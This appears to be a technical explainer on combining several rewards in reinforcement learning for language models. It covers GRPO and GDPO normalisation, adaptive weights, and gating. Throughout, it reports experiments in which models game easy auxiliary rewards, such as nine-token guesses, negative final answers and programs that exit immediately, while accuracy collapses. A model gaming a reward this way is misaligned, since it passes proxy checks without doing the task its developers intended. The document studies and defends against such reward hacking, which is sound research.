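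Clipping does not suit the warehouse. With weights of 26 for safety and 16 for parcels, a spill gives a reward of −26 and a parcel gives 1.6. After clipping, the spill gives −1 and the parcel gives 1, so the robot gains by crossing for two parcels even with a spill. Raising the safety weight to 26,000 would make no difference, because the spill's reward would still be clipped to −1.

*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* introduced PopArt, which handles large rewards without clipping them. PopArt tracks the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the returns and trains the network to predict $(G-\mu)/\sigma$ instead of the return $G$. Whenever $\mu$ and $\sigma$ change, it adjusts the network's last layer so that the predictions, converted back to the original units, stay the same. Because PopArt divides the whole return by one number, the penalty for a spill still equals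 the reward for 16 parcels.

*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained one agent on 57 Atari games, using PopArt to rescale the returns. The agent's median score was 110 per cent of the human level with clipped rewards and 101 per cent with unclipped rewards. Without PopArt, the same agent barely reached 60 per cent with clipped rewards and stayed close to 0 with unclipped rewards. A designer who needs large penalties to stay large relative to other rewards can therefore rescale the returns instead of clipping the rewards.

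### How GRPO erases a weight

Many developers now train language models with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of $n$ responses, and response $i$ receives a composite reward $r_i$. GRPO converts the rewards into *advantages*,

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean reward in the group and $s$ the standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

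Suppose a correct response earns 1 and a short one earns 0.1. On a hard problem, the model writes four responses. None is correct and one is short, so the rewards are $(0.1, 0, 0, 0)$. The mean is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.0433, so the short response has an advantage of $0.075/0.0433=1.73$. If a short response earned 1 instead, the rewards would be $(1, 0, 0, 0)$, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433, and the advantage would still be $0.75/0.433=1.73$.

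Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, derive the general rule. If $K$ of the $n$ responses earn a bonus of $w$ and the responses do not differ otherwise, a response with the bonus is $w(n-K)/n$ above the mean, and the standard deviation is $w\sqrt{K(n-K)}/n$. The advantage is therefore

$$A=\frac{w(n-K)/n}{w\sqrt{K(n-K)}/n}=\sqrt{\frac{n-K}{K}},$$

which does not contain $w$. Most code adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so a weight would have to be about as small as that constant to have any effect.

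The weight has an effect again once one response is correct. With rewards of $(1, 0.1, 0, 0)$, the short wrong answer has an advantage of −0.42, so training discourages it. With equal weights, the rewards would be $(1, 1, 0, 0)$, and training would encourage the short wrong answer as strongly as the correct one.

The weight also has no effect when all four responses are correct and one is short. This is much less worrying, because strict priority also lets the lower-priority signal decide between equally good options. But when every response is wrong, a model trained on correctness alone would learn nothing from the group, whereas the composite reward trains it at full strength to be brief.

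Groups with no correct answer are common on hard prompts. If the model solves a problem 5 per cent of the time, 81 per cent of groups of four answers and 44 per cent of groups of sixteen contain no correct answer.

Li and colleagues calculated how much this matters with a simplified model of training on one prompt. Each response either does nothing useful, attempts the main task and succeeds with probability $\rho$, or tries for the auxiliary reward and always gets it. No response earns both rewards. If the algorithm subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, the policy ends up attempting the main task whenever the ratio of the auxiliary weight to the main weight is below $\rho$. Comparing the expected rewards gives the same threshold.

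GRPO with groups of eight behaves differently. At $\rho=0.9$, any auxiliary weight below the main weight is safe. At $\rho=0.5$, the largest safe auxiliary weight is 0.52 times the main weight if the policy starts out mostly attempting the main task, and 0.29 times if it starts out mostly collecting the auxiliary reward. At $\rho=0.2$, even 0.001 times the main weight is too much from either start, although attempting the main task has 200 times the expected reward of collecting the auxiliary one.

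Suppose seven responses attempt the main task with a 20 per cent chance of success each, and the eighth collects the tiny auxiliary reward instead. With probability 0.21, all seven fail and the eighth has an advantage of $\sqrt7$, or about 2.65. If at least one of the seven succeeds, the eighth has a negative advantage, averaging about −0.53. Its overall average advantage is therefore $0.21\times2.65-0.79\times0.53$, or about 0.13. Since this is positive, training makes collecting the auxiliary reward more common.

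The same thing happened in real training runs. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on mathematics problems and added an auxiliary reward for any negative final answer, to imitate a flaw in a grader. Across runs, they varied the weight of this reward from 0.1 to 0.5 and put the remaining weight on correctness. Nearly all answers ended up negative in every run, though this took longer with smaller weights. Only 2 to 3 per cent of answers were correct, compared with 31 per cent after training on correctness alone.

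A weight that is safe in one setting can also fail in another. On the larger Qwen3-4B, a weight of 0.1 on negative answers did little harm. But when the auxiliary reward was for responses under 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the same weight led to guesses that averaged nine tokens. Li and colleagues conclude that reweighting is unreliable and propose giving the auxiliary reward only when the model succeeds at the main task.

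### Normalising each reward separately

In January 2026, Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA proposed a different repair in *GDPO*. They start from the observation that GRPO maps many different combinations of rewards to the same advantages. Suppose there are two responses and two rewards, and each reward is either 0 or 1. If the first response earns neither reward and the second earns both, the totals are $(0, 2)$ and the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. The advantages are the same when the totals are $(0, 1)$ or $(1, 2)$, so satisfying both rewards earns no more credit than satisfying one. (Liu and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, which divides by $n-1$; the population version used above would give −1 and 1.)

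Adding the rewards together loses information even before the division, because responses with the same total receive the same advantage regardless of which rewards make up that total. *BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, proves this for any number of rewards and shows that normalising each reward separately generally avoids the loss.

That is what Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, does. If $r_{k,i}$ is the reward of response $i$ on signal $k$, GDPO calculates

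$$A_{k,i}=\frac{r_{k,i}-\bar r_k}{s_k},\qquad A_i=\sum_k w_k A_{k,i},$$

with a separate mean $\bar r_k$ and standard deviation $s_k$ for each signal. It then normalises the results once more across the whole batch of prompts, so that adding signals does not make the updates larger. In the example, the response that earns both rewards now has an advantage of 1.41 before this last step, twice that of a response that earns only one.

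GDPO preserves more distinctions than GRPO, but not all of them. In another example from Liu and colleagues, three responses earn $(1, 1, 0)$ on one signal and $(0, 0, 1)$ on the other. Every total is 1, so GRPO learns nothing. With equal weights, GDPO also gives zero advantages, contrary to what Liu and colleagues state, because the two signals are exact opposites and their normalised values cancel.

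More importantly for priorities, GDPO applies the weights after normalisation, so they no longer cancel. The table shows the advantage of the only short answer in the group of four wrong answers.

| Method | Weight 0.1 on brevity | Weight 1 on brevity |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.075 | 0.75 |
| GDPO, before the batch step | 0.173 | 1.73 |
| CorrGRPO | 0.075 | 0.75 |

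The last row shows the method from *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026). *CorrGRPO* shows that GRPO's variance is the sum of all the signals' variances and covariances, so a signal on a large scale can dominate it. In the paper's example, one of three rewards accounts for 91 per cent of the total. The method keeps the numerator of GRPO's formula, and thus the chosen weights, but replaces the covariances in the denominator with correlations, which do not depend on scale. If only one signal varies, the denominator is 1 and that signal keeps its weight.

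Hu and colleagues trained code-writing models on seven weighted rewards, the largest for passing every test. On held-out LeetCode problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with their method passed all tests 24.1 per cent of the time, compared with 15.8 per cent for GRPO and 16.2 per cent for GDPO. However, fewer of its programs ran without errors than with GRPO or GDPO.

Leaving out the division, seemingly the easiest repair, failed badly in one of Liu and colleagues' experiments. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Over five runs, GRPO produced the right format 76 per cent of the time on a separate test, GDPO 81 per cent, and GRPO without the division 0 per cent. They attribute the failure to unstable training. Another possible reason is that the division amplifies the format signal in groups where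 correctness doesn't vary, and that the model couldn't learn the format without this amplification.

The difference in range matters under ordinary GRPO too. *Two is better than one* (2026) explains that when two signals are added before normalisation, the one that varies more within the group dominates. If correctness has a standard deviation of 1.5 and format has one of 0.3, equal nominal weights give correctness five times the influence. This ratio also changes during training, because a signal hardly varies once the model has mastered it.

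GDPO removes these differences in spread, including ones the designer intended. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) notes that multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change its normalised value within a group. A designer who sets a penalty at 26 instead of 1 to give it priority therefore loses that priority under GDPO, and has to express it through the weights $w_k$ instead.

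Even then, the trade-off between rewards depends on how rare each success is. Suppose that eight of the sixteen answers in a group are correct and only one is short, and that the short one is wrong. With weights of 1 for correctness and 0.5 for brevity, the ordinary weighted sum is 1 for a correct answer and 0.5 for the short wrong one. Under GDPO, a correct answer has an advantage of $1-0.13=0.87$. The short wrong answer has an advantage of $-1+1.94=0.94$, because the only short answer in sixteen gets a normalised brevity reward of 3.87 before weighting. Training therefore favours the short wrong answer over the correct ones, although correctness has twice the weight.

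### When a smaller weight changes little

Liu and colleagues also tested whether weights can express a priority in practice. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model, on competition mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. They kept the correctness weight at 1 and varied the length weight from 1 to 0.25. The table shows the results, as percentages, on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. Before this training, the model got 55.4 per cent right and exceeded the limit in 85.6 per cent of responses.

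| Length weight | GRPO: correct | GRPO: too long | GDPO: correct | GDPO: too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2 | 2.1 | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 51.2 | 2.5 | 54.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 52.1 | 2.3 | 53.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.25 | 53.3 | 4.9 | 54.7 | 3.9 |
| 1, paid only if correct | 53.3 | 29.2 | 57.7 | 12.3 |

Halving the length weight barely changed how often the model exceeded the limit. Overlong responses became clearly more common only at a weight of 0.25, and they still stayed below 5 per cent. Accuracy rose slightly, but the test has only 30 problems, so one problem changes the score by more than three percentage points. When the length reward was given unconditionally, every trained version was less accurate on AIME than the original model. Accuracy was the main goal, and GDPO reduced it less than GRPO did at every weight.

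Liu and colleagues attribute the result to the length reward being easier to learn than the correctness reward. A model can learn to stop before 4,000 tokens on any problem, but it can learn to solve hard problems only slowly. In training runs with a smaller model and equal weights, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps under both GDPO and GRPO, while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered under GDPO, but it started to decline again under GRPO after about 400 steps.

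A smaller weight may slow this down but does little to stop it, because a weight matters only where the two signals conflict. If the model would get a problem wrong at any length, it loses no correctness reward by stopping early, and any positive length weight favours the shorter attempt. The habit of stopping early can then carry over to problems the model would have solved with more reasoning.

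In the last row of the table, a response earned the length reward only if its answer was also correct. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, above the original model's, but the share of overlong responses also rose, from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. Average accuracy over five mathematics tests rose from 68.8 to 70.4 per cent, so the gain was not due only to AIME's 30 problems. GRPO with the same reward gained less accuracy and exceeded the length limit more than twice as often on AIME.

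With this conditional reward, reducing the length weight had more of the expected effect. At a weight of 0.25, the share of overlong responses on AIME rose to 32.8 per cent with GDPO and 51.2 per cent with GRPO. Almost all of the increase with GDPO occurred as the weight fell from 1 to 0.75.

The auxiliary reward can be harder to learn than the main one. *SAW* (2026) describes tool-calling runs in which correctness levelled off quickly while the format reward was still changing. A designer has to check each reward's learning curve to find out which reward the model learns first.

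### Weights that adapt during training

If fixed weights let the easy signals dominate, one response is to change the weights during training. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, after equal fixed weights failed. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics with three rewards, each between 0 and 1, for a correct answer, the required format and a response within a length limit.

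Between steps 35 and 40 of a run with equal weights, the combined reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, so anyone watching only the combined reward would have thought that training was going well. The format and length rewards together rose from 1.187 to 1.883, out of 2, because the model had learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers, which earn 2 of the 3 available points. Once most responses looked like this, few groups contained a correct answer to learn from.

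Yuan and colleagues' method, AMRP, recalculates the weights from recent results. It raises the weight of a signal whose average is below that of the others, whose values vary a lot, or which has stopped improving. For signal $i$, with a recent average of $\mu_i$, a standard deviation of $\sigma_i$ and a recent change of $\Delta_i$, it multiplies three factors:

$$U_i=\operatorname{softplus}\big(k_s(\bar\mu-\mu_i)\big)\Big(1+\lambda\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i+\epsilon}\Big)\operatorname{softplus}(-k_p\Delta_i).$$

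Here $\bar\mu$ is the average over all signals, $k_s$, $\lambda$ and $k_p$ are settings, $\epsilon$ is a small constant, and $\operatorname{softplus}(x)=\ln(1+e^x)$ is a smooth function that is close to 0 for very negative $x$ and close to $x$ for large $x$. AMRP then scales the results so that the weights average 1.

At step 40 of the failed run, accuracy was 0.09 and the other two signals averaged about 0.94. If we ignore the second and third factors and use the mathematics setting, $k_s=5$, the weights would be about 2.6 for accuracy and 0.2 for each of the others. A short, well-formatted wrong answer would then earn 0.4 instead of 2.

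The table compares the final models on three mathematics tests, with every score on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Equal fixed weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

AMRP scored 23 points higher than fixed weights on accuracy, but 24 lower on format and 25 lower on length. If the three scores are averaged equally, the fixed weights come out ahead, at 75.4 against 66.8. AMRP is better only if accuracy matters more than format and length, as it would to most people here. The losses were largest on AIME, where only 43 per cent of AMRP's responses had the right format. Yuan and colleagues explain that hard problems need long solutions, which often reach the length limit before the model has finished the required layout.

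The learning algorithm also made a large difference. With equal fixed weights, average accuracy was 37.5 under GRPO, 52.5 under GDPO and 54.3 under PPO. PPO is an older method that uses learned value estimates instead of comparing responses within a group. AMRP raised these accuracies to 60.7, 57.2 and 57.8, respectively. Much of the original failure therefore seems to come from GRPO, not from equal weights alone. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

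### Lagging is not the same as important

AMRP helped accuracy because accuracy was both the most important signal and the one furthest behind. Nothing in its formula refers to importance.

Suppose a designer used this method for the warehouse robot and scored each signal from 0 to 1. The robot avoids the spill in 99 per cent of episodes, delivers 70 per cent of its parcels and scores 0.4 on battery use. Again with $k_s=5$ and only the first factor, the weights are about 0.24 for safety, 0.80 for parcels and 1.96 for battery use. Battery use now has eight times the weight of safety because its score is much lower. If 0.4 is the best possible battery score on this map, the score can never catch up and battery use will keep its high weight.

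The averages are not comparable. A 99 per cent success rate may be poor for avoiding collisions and excellent for delivering parcels on time, but the formula treats the two alike. Rewriting the battery score so that the same behaviour earns 0.8 would reduce that score's weight.

Raising the weight of the lowest signal does not reliably help that signal. Yuan and colleagues compared AMRP with an earlier rule that does only this. Under GRPO, the earlier rule raised average accuracy from 37.5 with equal fixed weights to 43.5, but it reduced accuracy on AIME, where accuracy was lowest, from 6.8 to 5.3. Under GDPO, it reduced average accuracy from 52.5 to 43.0, while format and length scores rose to almost 100.

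A designer can add a preference to AMRP by multiplying each signal's factor by a fixed number. Yuan and colleagues tried 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 for each of the other two signals. Average accuracy was 45.9 when they used these numbers as ordinary fixed weights and 60.2 when they used them as multipliers within AMRP. The multipliers did not improve on AMRP without a stated preference, which reached 60.7, perhaps because it already favoured accuracy heavily.

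For the warehouse robot, the safety multiplier would have to be more than eight times the battery multiplier to give safety and battery use equal weight, and even higher to protect the robot from a spill that hides many parcels. Without the safety multiplier, the weight on safety stays low until the robot has had enough accidents to lower its average safety score.

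## Paying a lesser reward only when the main task succeeds

With adaptive weights, an agent can still earn an auxiliary reward while failing at the main task. *Gating* prevents this by giving the auxiliary reward only when the agent also succeeds at the main task. Liu and colleagues gated their length reward in this way, giving it only for correct answers.

### What a gate pays for each outcome

If both signals are yes-or-no, an attempt can end in four ways. In the table, success on the main signal is worth 1 and the auxiliary reward is worth $\lambda$.

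| Rule | Neither | Auxiliary only | Main only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | $\lambda$ | 1 | $1+\lambda$ |
| Multiplicative gate | 0 | 0 | 1 | $1+\lambda$ |
| Conditional gate | −1 | −1 | 1 | $1+\lambda$ |
| Veto | −1 | −1 | 0 | $\lambda$ |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A multiplicative gate multiplies everything by the main signal. A conditional gate sets separate rewards for failure and success, and adds the auxiliary reward only to the one for success. *ETR* (2026), for example, trains a language model with a reward of −1 if its answer is wrong, and 1 plus a weighted bonus for efficient reasoning if its answer is correct. A veto replaces the whole reward with a penalty if the main task fails, and otherwise gives only the auxiliary reward.

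For yes-or-no signals, these gates are nearly the same. Adding 1 to every entry in the veto row gives the multiplicative row. Adding 1 to every entry in the conditional row and then halving the result gives the multiplicative row with half the bonus. The minimum rule also withholds the auxiliary reward after a failure, but unlike the others, it gives no reward for success on the main signal alone.

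The choice between a multiplicative and a conditional gate matters more when the main signal allows partial credit. With a multiplicative gate and $\lambda=1$, a half-right answer that earns the bonus scores $0.5\times2=1$, as much as a fully right answer without it. A conditional gate avoids this if the designer sets a high pass mark, but an answer just below the mark earns no more than a completely wrong one.

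*VideoGym* (2026) trains an agent to answer questions about long videos and gives it a bonus for retrieving relevant evidence only if the final answer is correct. It also lowers the reward for correct answers that the agent gives without searching the video. A penalty that applies only to correct answers has to stay smaller than the reward for being correct. Otherwise the agent gets more reward by answering wrongly.

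### The warehouse robot behind a gate

Suppose the robot's main signal is 1 if it stays out of the spill for the whole episode and 0 otherwise, and a multiplicative gate multiplies the parcel reward by that signal. Standing still scores 1, and delivering five parcels by a dry route scores 1.5. Crossing the spill scores 0 whether there are 15 parcels behind it or 15,000, so the designer no longer needs to know how many there are.

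The gate must apply to the whole episode. If it withholds the parcel reward only while the robot is in the spill, the robot can cross once and then earn the reward for every parcel on the other side. The state must also record whether the robot has crossed, because that determines the reward for the remaining parcels.

Once the robot has slipped, nothing it does can raise its score above 0, and neither a second spill nor abandoning its parcels lowers the score. A designer who wants to discourage further spills should keep an ordinary penalty for each spill alongside the gate.

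The number of parcels matters again when the spill is only a risk. If a narrow path leads to 30 parcels but carries a 20 per cent chance of slipping, its expected score is $0.8\times(1+3)=3.2$, so the robot prefers it to the safe route with five parcels. Strict priority would rule out the narrow path. The designer can limit the effect by capping the total bonus at $b$. If the robot could stand still safely, it would then never accept a chance of slipping above $b/(1+b)$, or about 9 per cent for $b=0.1$.

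### Gates and group comparisons

In GRPO, giving the brevity reward only to correct responses prevents the worst effect of normalisation. Without this gate, if all four responses to a hard problem are wrong and only one is short, the short one gets an advantage of 1.73, however small the weight on brevity. With the gate, all four get a reward of 0, so the model learns nothing from the group. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) likewise gives a length reward only to correct answers, so that one wrong answer isn't favoured over another for its length.

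Even with a gate, GRPO can discourage a correct answer. *GDEPO* (2026) proves that a correct answer can get a negative advantage when the designer adds auxiliary rewards to correctness without a gate. For an example with a gate, suppose one response is wrong, one is correct but long, and two are correct and short. With $\lambda=1$ they earn 0, 1, 2 and 2. The mean is 1.25, so the long correct answer gets a negative advantage and training makes it less likely.

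*ExTra* (2026) avoids this by adding its auxiliary reward, a novelty bonus that only correct responses can receive, after normalisation. The method first calculates advantages from correctness alone, which are positive for every correct response in a mixed group and negative for every wrong one. It then adds a multiple of the novelty bonus. Nothing rescales the bonus afterwards, so its coefficient also gives it the same weight in every group. When every response in a group is correct, only novelty provides a learning signal, and when every response is wrong, there is no signal.

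### Why equal treatment favours the easier reward

Li and colleagues give the most detailed case for gating. In the simplified version of their model, no response could earn both rewards. The full version adds a number $\eta$, the *compatibility* of the two signals, which is the probability that a response satisfies both at once. As before, $\rho$ measures how often an attempt at the main task succeeds, now among attempts that don't satisfy both. The policy chooses among three behaviours, with these probabilities for each outcome:

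| Behaviour | Neither | Auxiliary only | Main only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing useful | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pursue the auxiliary reward | 0 | $1-\eta$ | 0 | $\eta$ |
| Pursue the main task | $(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$ | 0 | $(1-\eta)\rho$ | $\eta$ |

A rule for combining the signals is *symmetric* if swapping them leaves the composite reward unchanged, as with a sum or an average. The first theorem concerns symmetric rules that give more reward for one success than for none and never give less for an extra success. If $\eta$ and $\rho$ are both below 1, the probability that a policy trained with GRPO pursues the auxiliary reward approaches 1 from any starting policy, including one that nearly always pursues the main task.

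The reason is a difference in reliability. Both behaviours satisfy both signals equally often. The rest of the time, the auxiliary behaviour always earns the reward for one success, while the main behaviour earns the same amount only with probability $\rho$. If $f(\text{main},\text{auxiliary})$ is the composite reward, the auxiliary behaviour has the higher expected reward by

$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,[f(1,0)-f(0,0)].$$

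If the reward is the average of the two signals, the expected rewards at $\eta=0.1$ and $\rho=0.9$ are 0.55 and 0.505. Normalising rewards within a group doesn't reverse this order, because raising a response's reward never lowers its advantage.

Early results can be misleading. In a calculation with those values, the policy initially pursued the main task 45 per cent of the time and the auxiliary reward 5 per cent. At first, training made the main task more common, because both behaviours earned more reward than doing nothing and the policy tried the main task far more often. The auxiliary behaviour then took over, reaching 99 per cent after about 10,000 updates. If the true values are 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for the auxiliary signal, the resulting policy is worth 0.19, compared with about 0.83 for one that always pursues the main task.

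This theorem shows a fault in the reward rather than in GRPO, because Li and colleagues prove the same result for exact policy gradient, which follows the expected reward without any normalisation. A designer could predict this result by comparing 0.55 with 0.505. The theorem describes long-run behaviour, and one calculation with $\rho=0.5$ and $\eta=0.8$ needed a million updates.

It isn't always a mistake for the auxiliary reward to take over. If the two signals really are worth 0.9 and 0.1, the main task is the better choice only when $\rho$ exceeds one ninth. Below that, its rare successes don't make up for the auxiliary reward the agent gives up.

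### Trust-anchored gating

The remedy that Li and colleagues propose is *trust-anchored gating*. The designer selects one signal as the *anchor*, $R_{\text{main}}$, and combines it with the auxiliary signals $R_k$ as follows:

$$R=R_{\text{main}}\,\frac{1+\sum_k\lambda_kR_k}{1+\sum_k\lambda_k}.$$

With one auxiliary signal and $\lambda=1$, a response earns 0 if it fails the main task, 0.5 if it succeeds only on the main task, and 1 if it also succeeds on the auxiliary signal. This reward is the multiplicative gate, scaled so that its maximum is 1.

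The second theorem states that this reward reverses the outcome. GRPO ends up pursuing the main task from any starting policy and for any positive $\lambda$, provided that the main task is the anchor, $\eta$ is below 1 and $\rho$ is above 0. An auxiliary-only response now has the lowest reward in its group, so its advantage is never positive. The main behaviour's expected reward is higher by $(1-\eta)\rho/(1+\lambda)$, which is 0.405 for $\eta=0.1$, $\rho=0.9$ and $\lambda=1$. In the calculation above, the gated policy reached 99 per cent after 395 updates.

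The claim that any positive $\lambda$ works depends on the assumption that both behaviours satisfy both signals with the same probability $\eta$, so the policy never has to give up accuracy for a better chance of earning the bonus. Real models do have to make this trade-off. Suppose a long solution is correct 80 per cent of the time and a short one 45 per cent. At $\lambda=1$, the long solution has an expected reward of $0.8\times0.5=0.40$ and the short one $0.45\times1=0.45$, so the gated reward favours the short one. At $\lambda=0.25$, a correct long solution earns 0.8, so the long solution has the higher expected reward, 0.64 compared with 0.45.

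More auxiliary signals make this worse. With twelve of them, each with $\lambda_k=1$, a correct answer that satisfies none of them earns only $1/13$ of the maximum reward. A style of answer that satisfies all twelve earns more on average, even if it is correct only 8 per cent of the time. The gate stops the agent from earning minor rewards for wrong answers, but the designer still has to keep the sum of the $\lambda_k$ small.

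### The experiments

Li and colleagues tested the gate by training Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on hard mathematics problems, with responses of up to 512 tokens and the same two auxiliary rewards as in their fixed-weight runs. Responses under 200 tokens are sometimes correct, but only about 5 per cent of the problems have a negative answer. Li and colleagues measured *pass@4*, the share of 1,498 held-out problems that the model solves at least once in four attempts. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B.

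| Training reward | Brevity: pass@4 | Brevity: mean tokens | Negative answer: pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.076 | 497 | 0.076 |
| Correctness alone | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 |
| Average of both | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 |
| Minimum of both | 0.219 | 9 | 0.051 |
| Lagrangian | 0.222 | 9 | 0.040 |
| Each signal normalised separately | 0.217 | 9 | 0.021 |
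| Gate, $\lambda=1$ | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 |

With the brevity reward, every method except the gate led the model to give only a guess of about nine tokens. The average scored 0.220 over four attempts and 0.207 on a single one, so the model was mostly repeating the same guess. The gate kept most of the accuracy and shortened responses by 44 per cent compared with training on correctness alone.

The weights of 0.9 and 0.1 preserved pass@4 only on Qwen3-4B with the negative-answer reward, where it stayed at 0.616. On Qwen3-1.7B, they reduced it to 0.040.

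A gate must also reward success on the main signal alone, as the failure of the minimum rule shows. The rule gives no reward for a wrong answer, but it also gives none for a correct answer over 200 tokens. With the negative-answer reward, the model could get a reward only on the 5 per cent of problems with a negative solution.

The *Lagrangian* method adjusts the auxiliary weight during training to meet a constraint. In this experiment, the constraint required at least half of the responses to earn the auxiliary reward. A designer who puts correctness first would have constrained correctness instead, so the result is only weak evidence against constraints in general. It does show that the damage can persist after the auxiliary reward is removed. Once more than half of the responses earned that reward, the method cut the auxiliary weight to zero within about twenty steps and trained on correctness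 alone, but the model never recovered. By then nearly all its responses were probably the same guess, so GRPO had few differences between responses to learn from.

A penalty for moving away from the original model didn't help either. A weak one failed to prevent the collapse, and a strong one stopped the model from learning the task.

#### What the gate cost

The gated brevity reward lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on single attempts from 0.503 to 0.438, a larger drop than in pass@4. On Qwen3-1.7B, 16 per cent of responses were short and correct, and 39 per cent were short and wrong. After training on correctness alone, only 11 per cent were short. The gate never directly rewarded a short wrong answer, so the model seems to have learned to give short responses even to problems it couldn't solve.

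Two Llama models lost more accuracy. Both were correct on 77 per cent of single attempts after training on correctness alone, but on only 66 and 63 per cent with gated brevity. The Lagrangian method kept both above 60 per cent, and for each model some of the other rules kept accuracy between 55 and 62 per cent, so gating had a much smaller advantage than on Qwen. With the negative-answer reward, however, accuracy collapsed on both Llama models under the other methods, while gating matched the accuracy of training on correctness alone.

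On the larger Qwen3-30B, the average did no visible harm for most of a run with the negative-answer reward, but accuracy then fell to 0.044. The gated run ended with an accuracy of 0.711.

#### Programs that run fast

A second set of experiments rewarded programs for passing all their tests and for running quickly. Some correct programs could meet a time limit of 60 milliseconds, but none could meet a limit of 3 milliseconds. Under the shorter limit, the easiest way to earn the speed reward was to write a program that exited immediately.

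Qwen3-4B had a pass@4 of 0.593 after training on correctness alone. Averaging the rewards reduced this to 0.350 with the looser limit and 0.108 with the tighter one, while gating kept it at 0.595 and 0.585. The gated programs also ran somewhat faster, taking 434 milliseconds on average instead of 486. On one problem, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B learned to use a single pass through the data when trained with the gate, but a slow nested loop when trained on correctness alone. The test set had only 185 problems, so small differences mean little, but the gap between gating and averaging is large.

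These results come from a preprint, and the researchers chose auxiliary rewards that were easy to exploit. The signals were all yes-or-no, and each task had one obvious main goal. The theorems make the same assumptions and cover only one auxiliary signal, but one experiment used two, brevity and negative answers. In that experiment, the gate kept Qwen3-4B's accuracy at 0.452, while the sum reduced it to 0.018. Nobody has yet shown that the method works as well with graded scores for qualities such as tone, or with several equally important goals.

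### Choosing the anchor by how far the model moves

Usually the designer knows which signal matters most and can make it the anchor. When the designer doesn't know, Li and colleagues train a separate copy of the model on each signal alone for 300 steps, measure how far each copy has moved from the original, and choose the signal whose copy moved least. Joint training then starts from the original model.

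The method assumes that loopholes lead to behaviour that is unusual for the original model. That model almost never answers a hard problem with a nine-token guess, so a copy that always does so has moved far from it. Learning to solve more problems changes the model less. In eight comparisons across mathematics and programming, the copy trained on the auxiliary signal moved 2.8 to 23 times as far as the one trained on correctness, so the method selected correctness every time.

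The distance is a KL divergence. Li and colleagues sample responses from the trained copy and compare each token's probability under the copy and under the original, so a loophole that the original would hardly ever produce gives a large value. The KL divergence in the other direction uses samples from the original, where the loophole would hardly ever appear. For Qwen3-4B with brevity, that measure was 0.15 for the brevity copy and 0.68 for the correctness copy, so it would have selected brevity.

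Even in the right direction, the test measures how unusual a behaviour is rather than how much it matters. In the simplified model, a copy that has fully learned a behaviour has moved by $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the behaviour's original probability. Suppose a model formats 60 per cent of its responses properly but solves only 5 per cent of its problems. The distances are 0.51 for format and 3.0 for correctness, so the method would make format the anchor and reward correctness only in well-formatted answers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small distance doesn't guarantee that a signal reflects what the designer wants.

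### A search agent with a smooth gate

Verma (2026), a practitioner, reaches a similar conclusion with graded signals in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. The account describes a 4-billion-parameter language model that answers questions with a search tool. The reward was initially a weighted sum of the answer's F1 score, a bonus for using the retrieved text, and penalties for the number of searches, repeated queries and malformed tool calls.

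At step 500 the agent gave exactly the right answer about 26.8 per cent of the time. By step 1,000 the training reward had risen to about 0.50, but accuracy had fallen to 19.9 per cent. Training collapsed at step 1,302 with overlong responses. Verma doubled the length limit, and training collapsed again at step 1,416.

The new reward multiplied everything except F1 by a gate:

$$R=F_1+F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\times(\text{bonus}-\text{penalties}),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

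The gate is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 for an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Verma's better argument for preferring it to an on-off gate is that partly correct answers still earn some credit for good searching. Verma also argues that it keeps the reward differentiable, but that argument is doubtful because GRPO never differentiates the reward.

The smooth gate still allows some trade-offs between F1 and the bonus. If the bonus can reach 1, an answer with an F1 of 0.5 and the full bonus scores 0.81, more than an answer with an F1 of 0.7 and no bonus. The penalties also need a limit, because if they exceed the bonus by more than about 1.37, a perfect answer scores below 0 and the agent would score higher by answering wrongly.

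Verma tested the design by removing parts of it. With F1 alone, the agent made far too many searches and training collapsed at around step 600. A run with the ungated sum didn't collapse, but it performed worse than with the gate. The gate therefore seems to have improved the agent, but it wasn't needed to prevent collapse. Normalising each signal separately didn't beat the gated reward in any of four attempts, which Verma attributes to the strong correlation between the signals.

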